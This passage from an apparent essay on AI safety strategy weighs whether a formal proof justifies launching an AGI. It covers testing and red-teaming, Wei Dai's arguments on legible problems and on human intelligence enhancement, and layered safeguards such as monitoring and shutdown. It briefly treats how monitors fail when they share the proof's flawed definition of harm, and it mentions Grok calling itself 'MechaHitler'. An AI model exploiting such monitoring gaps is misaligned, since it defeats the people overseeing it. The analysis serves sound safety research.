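Proofs and tests can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A proof covers cases that nobody thought of testing. A test runs the real system, so it can reveal faults that the proof doesn't cover, but only in the situations tested. After 3,000 random tests without a failure, the testers can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate in such situations is below one in a thousand. Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, is better at finding rare failures. But a red team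 may find nothing only because it lacked skill or time, and an AGI might be better at finding failures than the people on the team.

### Would an unproved design definitely fail?

MIRI's slogan was that an AI proved correct "might work" and one without a proof "definitely won't work". The first half fits the formula, which gives a risk above zero even with a proof. The second half is too strong, even for cryptography. Nobody has proved that the AES cipher is secure, but people trust it because cryptographers have attacked it in public for more than two decades without breaking it in practice.

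The slogan is more convincing as a claim about what people can know. An AGI cannot be tested by decades of public attack before anyone depends on it, and designers are poor judges of their own systems. The makers of the Enigma cipher machine added a part that sent each letter back through the rotors. This looked like extra protection, but it meant that the machine never encrypted a letter as itself, which helped codebreakers. An AGI with neither a proof nor a long record of surviving attacks might work, but its makers would have little reason to expect it to.

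Engineers who understood why a design was safe, and had checked that understanding on weaker systems, would have some grounds for confidence even without a complete proof.

### When a proof brings the launch forward

Even a proof that lowers the risk of a design can do harm if a company launches the design because of it. Suppose that launching without a proof carries a 20 per cent risk and launching with one carries 12.9 per cent. If the company would have launched anyway, the proof cuts the risk by about a third. If the company would have waited, the proof exposes everyone to a 12.9 per cent risk that they would not yet have faced. On balance, the proof increases the risk if the chance that the company would have launched without it is below 64 per cent.

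This calculation treats waiting as safe. In reality, a competitor might launch something worse in the meantime, which would make the proof look better.

*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Dai, 2025) argued that work on highly legible safety problems may do more harm than good. Dai called a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and assumed that they are unlikely to allow a launch while they can see that such a problem is unsolved. Solving it therefore brings the launch forward and leaves less time for the problems they do not notice. Dai also concluded that drawing attention to a hidden problem is almost as good as solving it.

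The post's argument applies well to proofs, though the post is not about them. A chief executive who cannot read Lean can still understand the word "proved". The most likely gap is in the specification, and noticing it may take philosophical judgement.

Commenters on the post doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders will launch regardless of the problems they can see, a proof can only help. Dai also mentioned a reply, which he attributed to Paul Christiano, that researchers may have to solve the legible problems first to learn how to solve the others. That is a better argument for proofs about small systems than for a proof used to justify a launch.

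The operators of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York relied on a flawed safety argument for five years. The argument put the risk of destroying the Earth at less than two in a billion a year, partly because the Moon and stars have survived natural collisions of the same kind. In 2005 Max Tegmark, who later co-wrote *Provably safe systems*, and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's own survival was weaker evidence than it seemed, because nobody would be around to observe a world where such a disaster had happened. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion a year, so the conclusion held, but the operators had not known that during those five years.

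### What Dai wanted instead

In a separate 2011 post, Dai wrote that people of current intelligence had a low chance of building a Friendly AI, even with unlimited money, and a high risk of building an unfriendly one by accident. Humans seemed to him barely clever enough to build any superintelligence, and he would have been surprised if building a friendly one took no more intelligence. He preferred to first increase the number of exceptionally intelligent people, through cloning or embryo selection, and to try to delay all significant AI work until they had grown up. Other possible routes to greater intelligence were drugs, brain surgery and software copies of human minds. He thought the future would be more likely to keep some human values if such a project went wrong than if an attempt at Friendly AI did.

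Yudkowsky had already argued against waiting, because if building an AI was easier than enhancing people, researchers who put off working on Friendly AI might find that somebody else had built an unfriendly one first. Dai answered that working on Friendly AI right away would not help if friendliness was the hard part, because the attempt would take resources from enhancement and might help others build an unfriendly AI. Yudkowsky later moved much closer to Dai's position. In a 2023 interview he said that alignment would not be solved in a few years and that he hoped human intelligence enhancement would work.

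This alternative depends on a long delay, because children born through embryo selection would need more than twenty years to become researchers. Dai's fourth premise was that there would not be decades to spare. If governments or companies did agree to wait that long, people working on proofs would have the same decades to improve their definitions, so the delay would be useful even if enhancement failed.

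In *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)*, Dai noted that he and the other critics of the Institute's plan agreed little on what to do instead. Their suggestions included computer security, better laws and institutions, and AI that answers questions but does not act on its own.

His recent concerns are more philosophical. *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, his November 2025 list, includes the need for AI systems to be good at philosophy before people rely on them for safety research. In a 2026 interview with Forethought, a research organisation, he discussed whether the wisdom of leading AI systems will inevitably lag behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. If it does, AI will be much better at proving that a system meets a definition of friendliness than at noticing that the definition is wrong.

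### Several safeguards at once

A company can combine a proof with other safety arguments. Ord and colleagues praised the safety argument for another accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, because it had three lines of defence against the fear that the machine would make dangerous black holes. Current physics implies that such black holes would evaporate almost at once. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays. If that was wrong too, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

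For an AGI, the other safeguards might be monitoring, limited access to equipment and a reliable way to switch the system off. If together they prevented three-quarters of the catastrophes that a failed proof would otherwise allow, the risk would fall from 12.9 to 3.2 per cent. Even a perfect specification would reduce it only to 5.7 per cent.

Independence between the proof and the other safeguards matters most here. If the same oversight also defeats the other safeguards in half of the cases where the proof fails, the risk is 8.0 per cent instead of 3.2. For example, a monitor built from the same definition of harm as the proof would miss the same harms. Ord and colleagues recommend having a separate team argue that a risk is real, which would help to find such oversights.

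Even a 3.2 per cent risk is enormous if the catastrophe would kill everyone. To illustrate their method, Ord and colleagues set a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, which for the 6.5 billion people then alive meant a risk of about one in 6.5 million. A 3.2 per cent risk is roughly 200,000 times higher. Some people object that such strict limits would forbid almost anything, since somebody can always imagine a disaster with a tiny probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. With figures like these, a proof would justify a launch only if waiting were more dangerous.
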